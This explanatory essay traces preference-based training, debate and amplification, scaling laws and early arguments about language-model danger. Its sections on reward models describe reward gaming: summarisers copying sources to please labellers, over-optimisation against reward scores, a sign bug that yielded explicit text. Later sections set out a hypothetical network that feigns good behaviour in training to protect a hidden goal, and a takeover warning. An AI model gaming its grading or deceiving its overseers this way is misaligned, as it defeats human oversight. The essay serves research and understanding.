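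The reward model scored most of the behaviour, so people had to judge less than 1 per cent of it. A simulated one-legged robot learned to do backflips from 900 comparisons, which took less than an hour, although nobody had written a formula for a good backflip. On robot tasks that did have a known score, 700 comparisons worked nearly as well as training on the score itself. Results on Atari games were more mixed. With human feedback, the program never got past the first level of Q\*bert, perhaps because short clips of that game are confusing. An Atari run cost only about $36 in labour at the American minimum wage and $25 in computing.

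The program could also learn the wrong behaviour from the reward model. When Christiano and colleagues collected comparisons only at the start of training, a program playing Pong sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to win any, so rallies went on endlessly. They concluded that people had to keep giving feedback as the program's behaviour changed.

Almost anyone can tell whether a robot has done a backflip, but it is much harder to tell whether an economic policy is wise or a long report is honest. In these harder cases, people usually use words to express what they want. In 2018, researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind proposed three ways to supervise AI systems on tasks that are too hard for people to judge alone.

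*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed that two AI systems argue for their answers to a question and a person decide which of them gave the most true and useful information. For example, if one recommends a holiday in Bali, the other can object that the traveller's passport will not arrive in time, and the first can reply that an express service takes only two weeks. The method relies on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie", which would make honesty the best way to win.

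In *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (2018), Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei proposed iterated amplification. A person splits a hard question into easier ones, has copies of the current model answer them, and combines the answers. The model is then trained to give the combined answer directly, which makes it a better assistant for the next round of harder questions.

*Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike, Krueger and colleagues, 2018) described recursive reward modelling, in which people use AI systems they have already trained to help them judge the next one. For example, someone training a machine to write fantasy novels could not read every draft, but could use assistants that summarise the plot, check the grammar and follow how the characters develop. People would have trained each assistant with feedback on its simpler task.

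These proposals had very little evidence behind them. Irving and colleagues tested debate on pictures of handwritten digits, where two programs took turns revealing single pixels to a weak image classifier. With six pixels, debate raised the classifier's accuracy from 59.4 to 88.9 per cent. The amplification team used five artificial problems, such as finding the distance between two points in a network, and had a hand-written program split up the questions in place of a person. Their results showed that the training could work without anyone supplying correct answers to the full problems, but not that people could divide real questions usefully. Leike and colleagues wrote that they did not know whether anyone could stop a capable system from exploiting flaws in its reward model, and called this "possibly the greatest weakness of reward modeling".

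All three methods would eventually need language, but in 2018 Irving and colleagues thought open-ended dialogue systems were still far from human performance. GPT-2 made a first attempt practical. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues, including Christiano, Irving and Amodei, applied the 2017 method to the 774-million-parameter version of GPT-2. They explained in the accompanying post, OpenAI's *Fine-tuning GPT-2 from human preferences* (2019), that they wanted to bring safety techniques closer to "machines talking to humans", which they considered the key to learning about human values. Language would also let people include a rule such as "don't lie" in the training.

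### Learning a reward from choices

For the experiments on style, the team first fine-tuned GPT-2 on a collection of books. They then gave it excerpts of 32 to 64 tokens and had it write up to 24 more. Labellers hired through Scale AI saw four continuations of each excerpt and picked the most "positive and happy" one or, in a separate experiment, the most vividly descriptive.

An earlier version of the experiment asked labellers to mark continuations from 1 to 10. Good labellers often used the scale differently from one another, and their marks drifted as the model changed. Asking them to choose between continuations avoided that problem, and offering four instead of two made better use of the time a labeller spent reading the excerpt.

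The reward model was a copy of GPT-2 with a new final layer that gave a single number, $r(x,y)$, for an excerpt $x$ and a continuation $y$. To turn the four scores into predictions, the program used the softmax formula, the same one that turns a language model's raw scores into probabilities for the next token. If the labeller chose continuation $b$, the loss, which training tries to make as small as possible, was

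$$\text{loss} = -\log \frac{e^{r(x,y_b)}}{\sum_{i=0}^{3} e^{r(x,y_i)}}$$

averaged over all the choices. The formula printed by Ziegler and colleagues lacks the minus sign. A program that minimised the printed version would learn to give the labeller's choice as low a probability as possible, so this must be a slip in the paper, since the trained models did move towards what labellers chose.

Here is an example with invented scores.

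| Continuation | Score $r$ | Predicted chance that the labeller picks it | Loss if the labeller does |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 64% | 0.44 |
| B | 1 | 24% | 1.44 |
| C | 0 | 9% | 2.44 |
| D | −1 | 3% | 3.44 |

If the labeller picks A, the reward model has predicted well and training changes it little. If the labeller picks D, the loss is large, and training raises D's score and lowers the others. Only the gaps between scores matter, because adding the same number to all four leaves the probabilities unchanged.

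### Keeping the text readable

Next, the team used the reward model to train GPT-2. GPT-2 generated two million continuations, far more than people could have read, and the reward model scored each one. A standard reinforcement learning method then made GPT-2 more likely to produce high-scoring text.

A high score alone is a poor training target. To show this, Ziegler and colleagues replaced the human labellers with a program that had learned to recognise favourable Amazon reviews, and trained GPT-2 to maximise the program's score with no other constraint. The trained model gave almost the same answer to unrelated excerpts, which included the words "sound flowed instantly easily easily easily". The program rated such text as 99.97 per cent likely to be positive. It had learned from real reviews, so its scores for text unlike any review meant very little.

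To prevent this, the team subtracted a penalty for drifting away from the original model's way of writing:

$$R = r(x,y) - \beta L, \qquad L = \log\frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\rho(y \mid x)}$$

Here $\rho(y|x)$ is the probability that the original model would write continuation $y$ after excerpt $x$, $\pi(y|x)$ is the same probability for the model in training, and $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. The average of $L$ over text written by the model in training is the Kullback-Leibler divergence between the two models, so researchers call this a KL penalty.

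Suppose $\beta$ is 0.1. A fluent, cheerful sentence scores 1.5, and training has made it 20 times as probable as it was under the original model. The logarithm of 20 is about 3, so the penalty is 0.3 and the total reward $R$ is 1.2. The reward model mistakenly gives a line of gibberish a score of 3, but the original model would almost never have written that line, and training has made it $10^{20}$ times as probable. The logarithm of $10^{20}$ is about 46, so the penalty is 4.6 and $R$ is −1.6, which is lower than the fluent sentence's total reward despite the higher score.

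Ziegler and colleagues also give the form of the best possible model under this trade-off:

$$\pi_{\text{opt}}(y|x) \propto \rho(y|x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

It starts from the original model's probabilities and multiplies each by a factor that grows with the score. Raising a continuation's score by one point makes it about 7 times as probable relative to the others when $\beta = 0.5$, and about 22,000 times as probable when $\beta = 0.1$. Text that the original model would hardly ever write starts with a probability near zero, so only a very high score can make it likely.

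The team adjusted $\beta$ during training to hold the divergence near a target of 10 for cheerful text and 6 for descriptive text. A divergence of 10 means that a typical continuation has become about 22,000 times as probable as before, which is an average factor of only about 1.5 per token over 24 tokens. Many small changes in word choice were enough to change the mood of a passage.

### Cheerful stories and copied summaries

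The style experiments needed little human work. After the model was trained on 5,000 comparisons, labellers preferred its continuations to those of plain GPT-2 for 88 per cent of excerpts when they judged cheerfulness, and 86 per cent when they judged description. Each figure is based on 1,024 excerpts, with three labellers deciding each one by majority vote. Training on 20,000 comparisons gave no clear improvement. In one excerpt, three characters walk up to the counter of a police station. Plain GPT-2 continued with someone asking whether he could help them, while one of the tuned model's versions had the constable stand up and smile, "obviously pleased to see them".

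Labellers also preferred this model 77 per cent of the time to one trained on the Amazon review program, so their choices reflected something that a ready-made measure of positive language did not capture. But these labellers came from the same pool of workers as those who had supplied the training choices. Ziegler and colleagues called this kind of evaluation "perilous", because it shows only that the model has learned what those workers choose. The researchers agreed with each other on the best continuation about 60 per cent of the time, but with a labeller only about 40 per cent of the time, compared with the 25 per cent expected from guessing.

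That gap caused a bigger problem in the next experiment. The team trained GPT-2 to summarise news articles and Reddit posts, using 60,000 comparisons for each. They told labellers to choose useful, accurate summaries and to mark down any that included information that wasn't in the original. The model learned to copy text from the originals, a behaviour the instructions had not mentioned.

OpenAI published the share of summary sentences copied word for word from the source. Its researchers also checked 30 summaries of each kind for accuracy.

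| Training | Sentences copied, news | Sentences copied, Reddit | Accurate, news | Accurate, Reddit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None beyond plain GPT-2 | 8% | 4% | 6 of 30 | 6 of 30 |
| Human-written summaries | 16% | 3% | 19 of 30 | 8 of 30 |
| Human choices | 98% | 71% | 29 of 30 | 26 of 30 |
| Both | 30% | 6% | 20 of 30 | 11 of 30 |

The team called the models trained only on human choices "smart copiers". These models did not always copy an article's opening sentences. The news model began its summaries with the article's first three words 78 per cent of the time, but only 1 per cent when the article opened with a phrase such as "Fully charged:". Plain GPT-2 also skipped such openings, which weakens the evidence that the trained model was using judgement.

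Copying helped accuracy, because a sentence lifted from an article usually stays true, whereas the models that paraphrased often swapped names or joined unrelated facts. If labellers had cared only about accuracy, copying would have been a good solution, though a dull one.

The labellers' other choices suggest that they used a different standard. They preferred the copied summaries to ones written by people for 96 per cent of Reddit posts and 84 per cent of news articles, although the researchers thought the human summaries were accurate and conveyed the main point better. Labellers also slightly preferred the first three sentences of the source to the trained model's summary, even though selecting those sentences requires no understanding. The researchers concluded that many labellers were saving time with a simple rule, which OpenAI described as "if the summary copies, then select it".

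The reward model had therefore learned the labellers' preferences fairly well, but the labellers were not judging what the researchers thought they were. Part of the problem was that labels had to come back within about 30 minutes, because the team wanted choices about the model's latest output throughout training. By the time Scale AI identified a careless labeller, some of that person's choices might already have been used to train the reward model.

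OpenAI released the code, and an outside attempt to use it was less successful. *GPT-2 Preference Learning for Music Generation* describes an experiment that used folk tunes written as text and about 7,400 ratings collected between November 2019 and January 2020. In a blind comparison, the tuned model's music won 93 times out of 210, which is compatible with no improvement. The experimenter suspected that there were too few ratings, and found that the music model easily got undeserved high scores from its reward model.

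For a time, the music experiment had also failed because OpenAI's code gave a fixed score of −1 to any continuation that lacked a full stop in the right place. The rule was a rough way to make samples end with a complete sentence. Tunes in this notation rarely contain full stops, so every tune got −1 and the model had nothing to learn from. Ziegler and colleagues had mentioned the rule in their paper, but it was easy to overlook. A reward designed for one task can contain assumptions that make it useless on another.

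### The night the reward was reversed

The most alarming result came from an error that the researchers introduced while reorganising their code, which reversed the sign of the reward. They left the model training overnight and found the problem only when it had finished. By then the model responded to every excerpt with sexually explicit text.

This followed from the labelling instructions, which required labellers to treat sexually explicit or otherwise offensive text as strongly negative and never choose it, even if its mood was happy. The reward model therefore learned to give such text very low scores, and the reversed training rewarded the text that scored lowest.

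The surprising part is that the text was fluent. In section 4.4 of their paper, Ziegler and colleagues explain that reversing the reward normally turns a model's writing into nonsense, but that this bug "also flipped the sign of the KL penalty". This is easy to misread. The intended reward is $r - \beta L$. If the error had reversed the score and the penalty once each, training would have maximised

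$$-r + \beta L$$

The second term now pays the model for moving away from normal writing, and the result would have been gibberish. The account makes sense if "the reward" means the total, $R$, which already contains the penalty. The error then reversed the penalty once by itself and once more as part of the total, so it returned to its original sign:

$$-(r + \beta L) = -r - \beta L$$

Only the score stayed reversed. *The true story of how GPT-2 became maximally lewd*, a video script by Jai and Writer, gives the same interpretation but notes that OpenAI never published the exact details. Deleting a single minus sign could have had this effect if the program used the same faulty quantity in both places.

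The next table shows the difference for three kinds of text, again with $\beta = 0.1$ and invented scores. The highest reward in each of the last three columns is in bold.

| Continuation | $r$ | $L$ | Intended reward | Total reversed | Total and penalty reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fluent and cheerful | 1.5 | 3 | **1.2** | −1.2 | −1.8 |
| Fluent and explicit | −3 | 3 | −3.3 | 3.3 | **2.7** |
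| Gibberish | −3 | 46 | −7.6 | **7.6** | −1.6 |

If only the total is reversed, gibberish easily scores highest, and anyone who looked at the output would see that the program was broken. With both reversals, the highest-scoring output is readable text of the kind that labellers liked least. The factor $e^{r/\beta}$ in the formula for the best possible model becomes $e^{-r/\beta}$, while the original model's probabilities still keep the writing natural.

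The part of the method that protected quality therefore also made the failure worse. Better labelling would not have helped, because the more accurately a reward model identifies bad text, the better a reversed program becomes at producing it. Ziegler and colleagues suggested a safeguard like the cord in Toyota's factories that lets any worker stop the production line. The labellers could notice that the text had gone wrong, but they could not stop the training.

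The harm was slight. Some people had to read unpleasant text, and the researchers lost a night's computing. Still, it is a rare example of a real system that worked effectively towards the opposite of its designers' aim. Most software errors make a program worse at its task, but here the training worked properly towards the wrong goal because a sign had been changed.

### Better labels, and too much optimisation

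A year later, a largely overlapping OpenAI team returned to summaries in *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020). They thought that the quality of the labels had held back the earlier work, so they gave the labellers detailed instructions, answered questions in a shared chat room and commented regularly on their work. They also collected comparisons in large batches between rounds of training, rather than during training, which left time to check the labels. Each round used all the comparisons gathered so far.

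Labellers now agreed with the researchers 77 per cent of the time, about as often as the researchers agreed with each other (73 per cent). Each comparison now involved two summaries instead of four, so guessing would give 50 per cent agreement, and these figures can't be compared directly with those from 2019. But labellers no longer seemed to be using a different standard from the researchers.

The team used GPT-3-style models with 1.3 and 6.7 billion parameters. They fine-tuned them on summaries that Reddit users had written of their own posts, then trained them on human choices with a KL penalty, as before. The data set contained nearly 65,000 comparisons.

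Labellers preferred the summaries of the smaller model trained with human feedback to the Reddit users' own 61 per cent of the time. For a model ten times as large that had learned only from the users' summaries, the figure was 43 per cent. Human feedback therefore improved the summaries more than a tenfold increase in size did, at least on this task. In one post, a nervous 20-year-old asks for advice about a first date at the beach. The author's own summary says the date comes after three years in a relationship and describes the author as "terrified". The 6.7-billion-parameter model's summary says that the two will cycle to the beach, and that the writer is nervous and excited and wants tips on what to bring.

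Some of the improvement came from length. The models had learned to write longer summaries, which can include more of the post. After the researchers corrected for this, labellers still preferred the larger model's summaries to the human ones about 65 per cent of the time, a drop of about five percentage points. The gains also carried over to news articles, although the models had trained only on Reddit posts. The larger model summarised news almost as well as a model of the same size that had trained on news summaries.

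The comparison with ordinary fine-tuning was not quite fair, because the labellers spent thousands of hours choosing between summaries, while the fine-tuned models learned from what Reddit users had already written. Stiennon and colleagues could not afford to have people write as many careful summaries, so they could not say how much of the gain came from the method and how much from better human data. Training the larger model with reinforcement learning also took the equivalent of about 320 days on a single graphics chip.

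They examined the reward model more closely than the 2019 team had. When they swapped the roles of the people in a summary, so that the wrong person did something, the larger reward model scored the correct version higher 97 per cent of the time. However, it was biased towards longer summaries. When labellers improved a summary by shortening it, the model scored the improved version higher only 63 per cent of the time, while people preferred it 76 per cent of the time.

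A system trained hard enough will exploit such weaknesses. To test how far this could go, Stiennon and colleagues trained a series of summarisers on an earlier reward model, using different strengths of KL penalty. With a strong penalty, the summaries stayed close to the starting model's, and people liked them better. As the penalty weakened, the reward model predicted further improvement, but people liked the summaries less, until eventually a higher score meant a worse summary.

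Even an accurate reward model can fail in this way. Suppose one summary in a thousand is nonsense that the reward model mistakenly scores above every good one. Someone who generates ten summaries and keeps the highest-scoring one will get nonsense about 1 per cent of the time. With 1,000 summaries, the figure is 63 per cent, and with 5,000 it is over 99 per cent. The reward model is equally accurate in each case, but a larger set of summaries is more likely to include one that it misjudges.

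The same problem occurs with measures that are not learned. ROUGE, a standard automatic measure, scores a summary by how many words and phrases it shares with one written by a person. When Stiennon and colleagues selected summaries for a high ROUGE score, quality stopped improving sooner and at a much lower level than when they used their reward model. Human feedback gave them a better target than ROUGE, but they could still optimise for it too heavily.

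They also pointed out that someone could use human feedback to train a model for any goal, such as being more persuasive or producing hateful text aimed at particular people. The reversed reward of 2019 had already produced a model of roughly that kind by accident. For tasks on which people disagree about what is good, they thought that the people affected by the technology should do some of the labelling and help researchers define the standard.

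### What happened to the larger plans

Summaries of Reddit posts are short enough for a person to check, but Stiennon and colleagues expected more capable systems to make subtler mistakes with worse consequences. Debate, amplification and recursive reward modelling were meant for that situation. OpenAI soon used human feedback in its products, starting with InstructGPT, but progress was slower on the plans for judging work that people cannot check.

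The original theoretical analysis of debate assumed that the honest side had unlimited computing power, but defending a true answer might take an impossibly long calculation. In *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023) designed new rules under which the honest side can win with a manageable amount of work, even against a dishonest opponent that does exponentially more. This makes debate more plausible as a way to train real systems, but the proof assumes idealised judges, so it cannot show how people will behave.

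*An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, 2025) sets out what a company would have to show before relying on debate. Its example is an AI system that does research inside an AI company and might sabotage it, for instance by producing false results. The company would need evidence that the system had become good at debate, that this skill made it mostly honest, that it would stay honest in use, and that its work could tolerate some errors. Irving and colleagues had started from the claim that winning and honesty were linked in 2018, and researchers still had to establish that link in 2025.

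The 2019 summary experiment gives a reason to doubt that human feedback could make a model behave better, since labellers rewarded a feature that was quick to check over the quality they were supposed to judge. *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (2026) makes a related objection to debate. Its instructions to the debating models fix the evidence and conclusion of each turn but vary the style of reasoning between them. A judge who responds to these differences is rewarding presentation, and a system trained to win would learn to present its arguments in the style the judge rewards.

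Christiano, whose 2017 work began this line of research, is also still worried about gamed rewards. At the Hinton Lectures in Toronto in November 2026, he said he saw a high risk of an AI takeover within three years. According to Forbes Australia's *'Sock puppets'* (2026), the concern is that training rewards models for high scores instead of for helping people, and that the models are learning to game the grading. The timescale is one expert's judgement, but OpenAI's researchers had observed the same mechanism on a small scale in 2019 and 2020. Anyone could detect the copying in those summaries by comparing them with their sources, but a more capable model may find flaws in the grading that are much harder to spot.

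Even when the grading is sound, a model may learn to behave well only in situations like those it trained on. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, written for the Anthropic group that studies the inner workings of models, Jack Lindsey (2026) reports that alignment training "often generalizes poorly". Efforts to shape the character of Anthropic's model Claude have often changed its behaviour only in narrow contexts. The early experiments could hardly have revealed this problem. Ziegler and colleagues tested their model for writing cheerful text on excerpts from the same collection of books they had used to train it, and the move from Reddit posts to news articles in 2020 changed the subject matter but kept the same task.

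## Did anyone expect language models to become dangerous in themselves?

Before GPT-3, a few researchers expected ordinary machine learning to produce systems that people could not control, but they rarely saw language models as the likely source. They wrote about trained systems in general and mostly had in mind programs that learn by trial and error. After OpenAI announced GPT-2, people on internet forums did discuss whether a text predictor could become superintelligent. The person who started one of the most direct discussions thought that such a route to superintelligence might be good news.

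### Prosaic AI

In November 2016 Paul Christiano, who co-wrote *Concrete Problems*, published an essay about "prosaic" AI, his term for a system that could match human behaviour without its makers having discovered anything fundamentally new about how intelligence works. They would build it by applying a great deal of computing power to known methods, such as neural networks and reinforcement learning. Christiano put the chance that people would build such a system at more than 10 per cent. He thought that if it was possible, there was a significant chance of broadly human-level AI within 10 to 20 years.

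He worried because reinforcement learning needs a reward that a computer can calculate, and nobody knew how to calculate whether a system was doing what people wanted. His example was an automated company that learns to maximise profit. While the company is weak, the law can restrain it and its shareholders benefit. A much more capable one might also make money by influencing governments, or by extortion and manipulation, and its owners might not be able to stop it. Developers could agree to tightly restrict such systems, but anyone who broke the agreement would gain an economic advantage.

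One objection was that nobody could do useful safety work before seeing what powerful AI looked like. Christiano replied that existing alignment proposals hardly depended on the details developers had yet to learn, so research could start at once. Other researchers, especially at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, objected that nobody could make prosaic AI safe and that people first had to understand intelligence much more deeply. Christiano considered the evidence for this weak, but if it was true, he wanted to know early, because laboratories would then have to coordinate to avoid a catastrophe.

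Christiano was explicit about the loss of control, but language models played no part in his argument. He expected the danger to come from reinforcement learning, because he thought other kinds of training would need new ideas to go beyond human performance. On this view, a program that only imitated web pages was not an obvious threat. Language models were more relevant to his premise that known methods might be enough to build advanced AI, because researchers were finding that the models kept improving as they grew.

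### How error falls with size

*Deep Learning Scaling is Predictable, Empirically* (Hestness, Narang and colleagues, 2017), from the Chinese internet company Baidu, measured this improvement in translation, language modelling, image processing and speech recognition. In all four, error followed a power law, so multiplying the training data by a fixed factor cut the error by a fixed percentage. No theory explained how steep the curves were. The team presented the curves as a guide for planning research and designing computers.

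Radford and colleagues found a similar regularity in GPT-2. Across its four sizes, performance on many tasks improved roughly in line with the logarithm of the number of parameters. The largest version still had room to improve on its training text, which suggested that a larger one would do better.

In January 2020 Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, gave these observations a precise form. They measured a model's loss, which is the average of $-\log p$, where $p$ is the probability that the model gave to the token that really came next. A lower loss means better predictions. When data and computing power are plentiful, the loss $L$ depends on the number of parameters $N$ as

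$$L(N) = \left(\frac{N_c}{N}\right)^{\alpha_N}$$

where $N_c$ is a fitted constant. The exponent $\alpha_N$ is about 0.076, according to *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a recent survey. Ten times as many parameters therefore multiply the loss by $10^{-0.076} \approx 0.84$, a cut of about 16 per cent.

| Parameters multiplied by | Loss multiplied by | Cut in loss |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.95 | 5% |
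| 10 | 0.84 | 16% |
| 100 | 0.70 | 30% |
| 1,000 | 0.59 | 41% |

Halving the loss this way would take about 9,000 times as many parameters. But small cuts in loss are larger than they look. Cutting a loss of 3 by 16 per cent, to 2.52, lowers the perplexity from about 20 to about 12.

A larger model also needs more text. The combined law, as *Not-Just-Scaling Laws* (2025) gives it, is

$$L(N,D) = \left(\left(\frac{N_c}{N}\right)^{\alpha_N/\alpha_D} + \frac{D_c}{D}\right)^{\alpha_D}$$

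where $D$ is the number of training tokens, $D_c$ is another fitted constant and $\alpha_D$ is about 0.095. The first term falls as the model grows and the second as the data grows. If a developer enlarges only the model, the second term soon accounts for most of the loss. The ratio of the exponents is 0.8, so a model with ten times the parameters needs about $10^{0.8} \approx 6.3$ times the text to keep the two terms in step.

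Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI found trends that held across more than seven orders of magnitude, while the width and depth of the network made little difference within a wide range. They advised spending most of any extra computing power on a larger model. For ten times the computing power, their figures implied about 5.4 times the parameters and 1.9 times the data. DeepMind's Chinchilla study of 2022 instead recommended increasing both by a factor of about 3.2. *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws* (2024) compares the two and notes that the OpenAI team, unlike DeepMind's, left out the parameters that represent the vocabulary and the positions of tokens. The Chinchilla law also includes a minimum loss for any model, because the next word of a text is not always predictable.

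The 2020 recipe was therefore wrong in an important detail, but the basic finding held up. A company could get better predictions by spending more money, without waiting for a new idea. Dario Amodei, who had helped write *Concrete Problems*, also co-wrote the 2020 paper, so at least one person who worried about AI accidents knew how regular this progress was. The paper, however, was mainly about how to use a computing budget efficiently. Scaling was also not yet widely accepted as a route to general intelligence, and even after GPT-3 its supporters complained that the idea was unpopular.

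### What a lower loss leaves open

Loss is averaged over every token in a text, so a large change in one ability may barely affect it. Suppose one token in 10,000 is the answer to an addition problem, and a model's loss on those tokens falls from 5, when it can only guess, to near 0 once it learns to add. The average loss then falls by about 0.0005, which nobody would notice on a curve near 3. A slight improvement in predicting commas could lower it by as much.

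GPT-3 soon provided a real example of an ability that the power law did not predict. Brown and colleagues tested models of several sizes on arithmetic, with worked examples in the prompt. The 13-billion-parameter model solved about half of the two-digit additions and under 10 per cent of the three-digit ones. The full 175-billion-parameter model solved all of the two-digit additions and about 80 per cent of the three-digit ones. The power law predicts only that this increase in size would cut the loss by about 18 per cent.

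Part of this jump may come from the scoring, which gave no credit for a nearly correct answer. If a model has to get three digits right and has a 45 per cent chance on each, it gets about 9 per cent of answers right. With a 93 per cent chance on each, it gets about 80 per cent right. A steady improvement on single digits can therefore look like a sudden new ability. But the whole answer matters to users, and a safety test that the smaller model passed would have given them little evidence about the larger one.

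The curves also hold only under fixed conditions. *Not-Just-Scaling Laws* points out that researchers usually keep the design and the training data the same when they measure the curves, and that the fitted numbers may change with the type of model. Two models with equal loss can be good at different things. In early 2020, a reader of Kaplan and colleagues could reasonably expect a larger GPT-2 to predict text better, but could not tell from the loss whether it would write working code, plan an attack or try to deceive anyone.

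### Goals inside a trained system

*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, published by Evan Hubinger and four co-authors in June 2019, described how a system could acquire goals that nobody had given it. During training, a learning algorithm (the "base optimiser") searches possible settings of a network's parameters for ones that perform well. The finished network usually doesn't search for anything. A program that recognises cats has a purpose but doesn't pursue a goal, just as a bottle cap keeps water in a bottle without trying to.

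For some tasks, however, the best network might run its own search. It would consider several actions, predict their results and choose the action that best met some internal standard. Such a network could cope with situations missing from its training without storing a separate response to each one. Hubinger and his co-authors call it a mesa-optimiser.

Training rewards a network for its actions, so any internal goal that leads to the same actions earns the same reward. Suppose a program learns to escape from mazes in which the exit always has a green door. "Find the exit" and "find a green door" work equally well, and a developer who looks only at the results cannot tell which one the program has learned. If it has learned to find a green door, then in a maze with a green cupboard it may plan its route skilfully but head for the cupboard instead of the exit. The paper's main analogy is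 with human beings. Evolution favoured ancestors who left many descendants, yet people pursue food, sex and status for their own sake, and many use contraception.

Inner alignment is the problem of making the network's internal goal match the one used in training. It remains even if the developers choose a perfect training goal. Christiano's automated company had a different problem, because profit was the wrong goal from the start.

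The most worrying case is a network that behaves well to protect a different goal. It would have to care about something beyond the current training step, understand that it is in training and roughly what earns reward, and expect training to end. It would then have a reason to perform well until its developers could no longer change it, and ordinary tests would show nothing wrong.

This argument was hypothetical and concerned trained systems in general. In 2019 nobody had an example of a network that deceived its developers in this way. GPT-2 did not look like a good candidate, since it kept no memory from one text to the next and was trained to predict one token at a time. But much of its training text was written by people with plans. A much better predictor might need to represent those plans, and nobody knew whether it would then only describe planning or also make plans of its own.

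### Was GPT-2 a step towards general intelligence?

*Implications of GPT-2*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, took up this question. The person who started it suggested that a future version of the model might write one side of a conversation so well that a judge could not tell it from a human. People could then have the model imitate a large group of AI safety researchers consulting one another, and ask this simulated group to solve the alignment problem. The attraction was that this superintelligence would not automatically try to maximise anything.

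A sceptic replied that training did minimise something, namely the loss. If a very capable network ended up with the goal of getting a perfect score on its current prediction, it might write something that led people to run it many more times on texts it could predict perfectly. Since it couldn't tell its current run from those later ones, from its point of view the current run would probably be one of the easy ones.

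The first participant thought this scenario assumed "ghosts in the machine". During training, a prediction has no effect on which text comes next, so a network that sacrificed accuracy to influence the future would get a worse score. After training, there is no correct next token and so no loss to minimise. The sceptic later decided that the scenario was better described as the kind of inner optimiser problem that Hubinger and his co-authors had in mind, and wanted to think about it more. "A text predictor has no aims" was a good reply to the simplest fear about GPT-2, but it depended on training that rewarded only next-token prediction and on the network not having developed a goal of its own.

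The two sides also disagreed about what GPT-2 could do. The sceptic predicted that it would often fail to give the median of five small numbers, such as 9, 2, 1, 6 and 8. Another participant cited DeepMind's work on transformers that learned to solve written mathematics problems, and later GPT-3's arithmetic.

Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist who wrote the blog Slate Star Codex, was more impressed by GPT-2. In his post *Do Neural Nets Dream Of Electric Hobbits?*, he argued that a program has to model the world to model language. When OpenAI gave GPT-2 an opening about Legolas and Gimli fighting orcs, its continuation added Aragorn, Gandalf and a ring, and had the heroes make speeches after their victory. The story also jumped from the battle to Rivendell and was inconsistent about whether there was one ring or two. Alexander compared this to a dream, in which the brain keeps predicting without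 checking its predictions against the senses. He also thought there might be a simpler explanation, that any weak prediction machine sounds like this.

A machine learning researcher objected that GPT-2 was just a pattern matcher that blended up the internet. Alexander answered that people also blend what they have read and heard, only more finely. His comparison is hard to test. The names in the battle scene often appear together in fan fiction, so a model could produce them from associations between words, with very little information about what happens in a battle.

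Sarah Constantin, a writer trained in mathematics, read the same samples and drew a different lesson in *Humans Who Are Not Concentrating Are Not General Intelligences*. The samples seemed normal when she skimmed them, but when she concentrated she noticed errors such as morning mist clearing as day turned to dusk and a human brain measuring one and a half cubic centimetres. She concluded that GPT-2 could pass for a person who was not paying attention, and that explicit reasoning was generally beyond machine learning at the time. She was alarmed by how cheaply people could use it to deceive others.

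The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus was more sceptical still. In *GPT-2 and the Nature of Intelligence*, published in The Gradient in January 2020, he granted that GPT-2's sentences were often stunningly fluent, but gave examples of simple questions that it got badly wrong. When told that there were six frogs on a log, two left and three joined, GPT-2 put the number at seventeen. Marcus thought that progress would require systems with explicit models of the world, not just more text.

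None of these three writers warned that GPT-2's successors might escape human control. Seeing GPT-2 as a step towards general intelligence did not necessarily make people fear it, and people who thought it stupid could still fear its effects. Marcus and Constantin described GPT-2 well, but its arithmetic errors were poor evidence about larger models, as GPT-3 showed within months.

### The octopus and the parrots

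In *Climbing towards NLU* (July 2020), the computational linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller raised a deeper objection, that no amount of text could teach a program what words mean. They defined meaning as a relation between an expression and what a speaker intends to communicate with it, which usually concerns something outside language. A model trained only on text has no access to those intentions.

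Bender and Koller illustrated this with two English speakers stranded on separate islands, who send each other messages through an underwater cable. A very intelligent octopus taps the cable. It has never seen the islands, but it is excellent at statistics and learns to predict how one person will reply to the other. Eventually it cuts the cable and answers in that person's place. The octopus can keep up small talk about sunsets. When the other islander sends plans for a coconut catapult, it can reply that this is a great idea, although it doesn't know what a coconut is. But when a bear attacks and the islander asks how to make a weapon out of some sticks, the octopus can't give a useful answer. Bender and Koller gave a similar request to GPT-2, and its answers would not have helped either.

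Bender and Koller's claim that the octopus does not understand follows from their definition of understanding. Their claim that it will fail when someone needs real help is a prediction about behaviour. An octopus that had read millions of messages, including many about bears and weapons, might give good advice and still lack understanding in their sense. They accepted that a system could learn more about meaning if its training included something besides text, such as images.

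Their argument is therefore a good reason not to infer understanding from fluent writing, but it gives little reason to expect a model to be harmless. Tay did not need to understand the Holocaust to deny it. If a computer runs a program's output as commands, a badly chosen command can delete a database whether or not the program understands it.

In March 2021 Bender, Timnit Gebru and two co-authors published *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*. They described a language model as a system that joins pieces of language according to how often they occur together, without reference to meaning. They were concerned about what such models already did. Training used a lot of energy, and people who gained little from the models might suffer much of the environmental harm. The training text over-represented the views of those who wrote most online, and was too large for anyone to document properly.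 Readers were likely to find meaning and intention in fluent output that had neither. The paper also warned that the race for larger models was taking research effort away from other approaches.

This argument fits the complaint that talk of future danger distracts from present harm, but the four authors made that complaint most explicitly two years later. In March 2023 an open letter called for a pause in training the most powerful AI systems and cited their paper. They replied that the letter focused on imagined future risks and ignored the exploitation of workers, theft of data and concentration of power already happening.

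The complaint that long-term worries drew attention and money away from present harms is plausible, since both are limited. It applies less well to the years before GPT-3, when hardly anyone was publicly warning that language models would escape control, and OpenAI's reports on GPT-2 dealt with bias and misuse. Some people also worked on both kinds of problem. Researchers with long-term worries developed training on human preferences, which companies later used to make ordinary chatbots less abusive. Showing that one concern displaced the other would require comparing how funding and research time changed as each became more popular.

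### How the arguments look in 2026

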